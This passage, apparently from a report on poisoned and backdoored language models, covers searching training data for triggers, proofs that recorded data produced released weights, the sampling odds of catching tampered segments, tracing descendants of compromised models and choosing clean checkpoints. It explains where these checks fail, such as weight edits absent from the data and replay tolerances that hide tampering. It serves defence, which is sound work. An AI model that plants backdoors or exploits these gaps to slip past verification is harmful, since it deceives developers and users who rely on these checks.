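Nine thousand commands with the same unfamiliar web address would be hard to miss. The smaller attack would have a 17% chance of producing none, and one or two could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary installation commands that a model writes after reading technical pages. The real rates might also be lower, because the poisoned documents are articles, not requests to an agent.

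This search can't find every backdoor. The Terminator model's training data never contained its trigger, so no document in that data would set off the backdoor. The Lazarus researchers edited the weights directly, so there is no reason to expect a search of the original training data to find their trigger.

### Proving which data produced the weights

An edit like Lazarus would show up if the developer could prove that the recorded training data produced the released weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call this a proof of training data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In the basic approach, the developer gives a checker the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The checker repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved. If somebody edited the weights at the end, the released weights won't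 match what the last stage of training produces.

Repeating all the training would cost as much as the original run, so a checker would normally repeat only a sample. Suppose the record has N segments, an attacker tampered with m of them, and the checker repeats k at random. The chance of missing every altered segment is about:

(1 − k/N)ᵐ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad segment, a checker must repeat about 2,600 of 10,000 training segments if 10 are bad, and 9,500 if only one is. A checker can improve the odds by starting with the segments in which the weights changed most.

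Repeating the training on different hardware also rarely gives exactly the same numbers. The checker has to allow some difference, which leaves room to hide tampering, as Liu and Tsai found with compressed models. Compression is far simpler than training, yet Liu and Tsai still needed details that no publisher had recorded.

A cryptographic proof could avoid the sampling and spare developers, who treat their data as a trade secret, from showing it to a checker. Computing time is still a serious obstacle. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and the smallest model in Hu's experiment has 60 times as many weights.

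Even a perfect proof would only establish that the data produced the weights. For Hu's agents, it would confirm that the developer had trained on 500,000 poisoned documents but wouldn't reveal that they were poisoned, so the developer would still have to search the data.

### Finding affected models after an attack

Records that don't prevent an attack can still help with the cleanup. In the Ultralytics case, the attackers later used a stolen publishing token to upload a second batch of malicious releases, which had no attestations. Nesbitt explains that investigators could therefore tell which releases came from the hijacked job and which from the token. They needed to know because replacing the token would not have fixed the job.

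After Miasma, Microsoft advised companies to find every system that had installed an affected version during the attack and to go back to a known good version. This is straightforward if a company has kept a list of what it installed. GUAC, a tool that Nesbitt describes, combines bills of materials and attestations into a searchable map, so a company can look up everything that depends on a bad component.

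Tracing the descendants of a compromised model is harder. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two derivations away from an original, such as a fine-tuned version of a fine-tuned version. An investigator can trace one of these only if both links are on record. If publishers recorded each link 29.6% of the time, the share of models that name a base model, and did so independently, the chance of finding both would be:

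0.296² ≈ 9%

The real figure is probably higher, since some models that list no base model don't have one, but it is still a poor basis for a recall. These metadata fields also don't reliably record links between models connected only through training data. In Boisvert's environment-poisoning experiment, the student model learned its backdoor from recordings of a different model, so its listed base model would have been clean.

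With a complete list of descendants, investigators would know which models to examine but not which ones have the backdoor. Zhan's results show that long fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor, and a descendant made before the attack may never have had one. Investigators who know the trigger can test each descendant. Otherwise, replacing all of them is safer.

The company also needs a clean version to go back to. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the base model will do. Saved checkpoints are much less useful when the poison is in pretraining data, because developers usually shuffle that data. With k poisoned documents scattered at random, the first one appears on average this far into the training:

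1 ÷ (k + 1)

With 2,500 poisoned documents, the last clean checkpoint would fall within the first 0.04% of training, so the developer would have to repeat nearly the whole run. A checkpoint saves more work if the poison arrived in a batch of data added late in training.

Records could also reduce the rewriting needed after the attack in Banerjee's coding-agent scenario. If the victims had logged which model version wrote each change, they could start by rewriting the changes made by the compromised versions.
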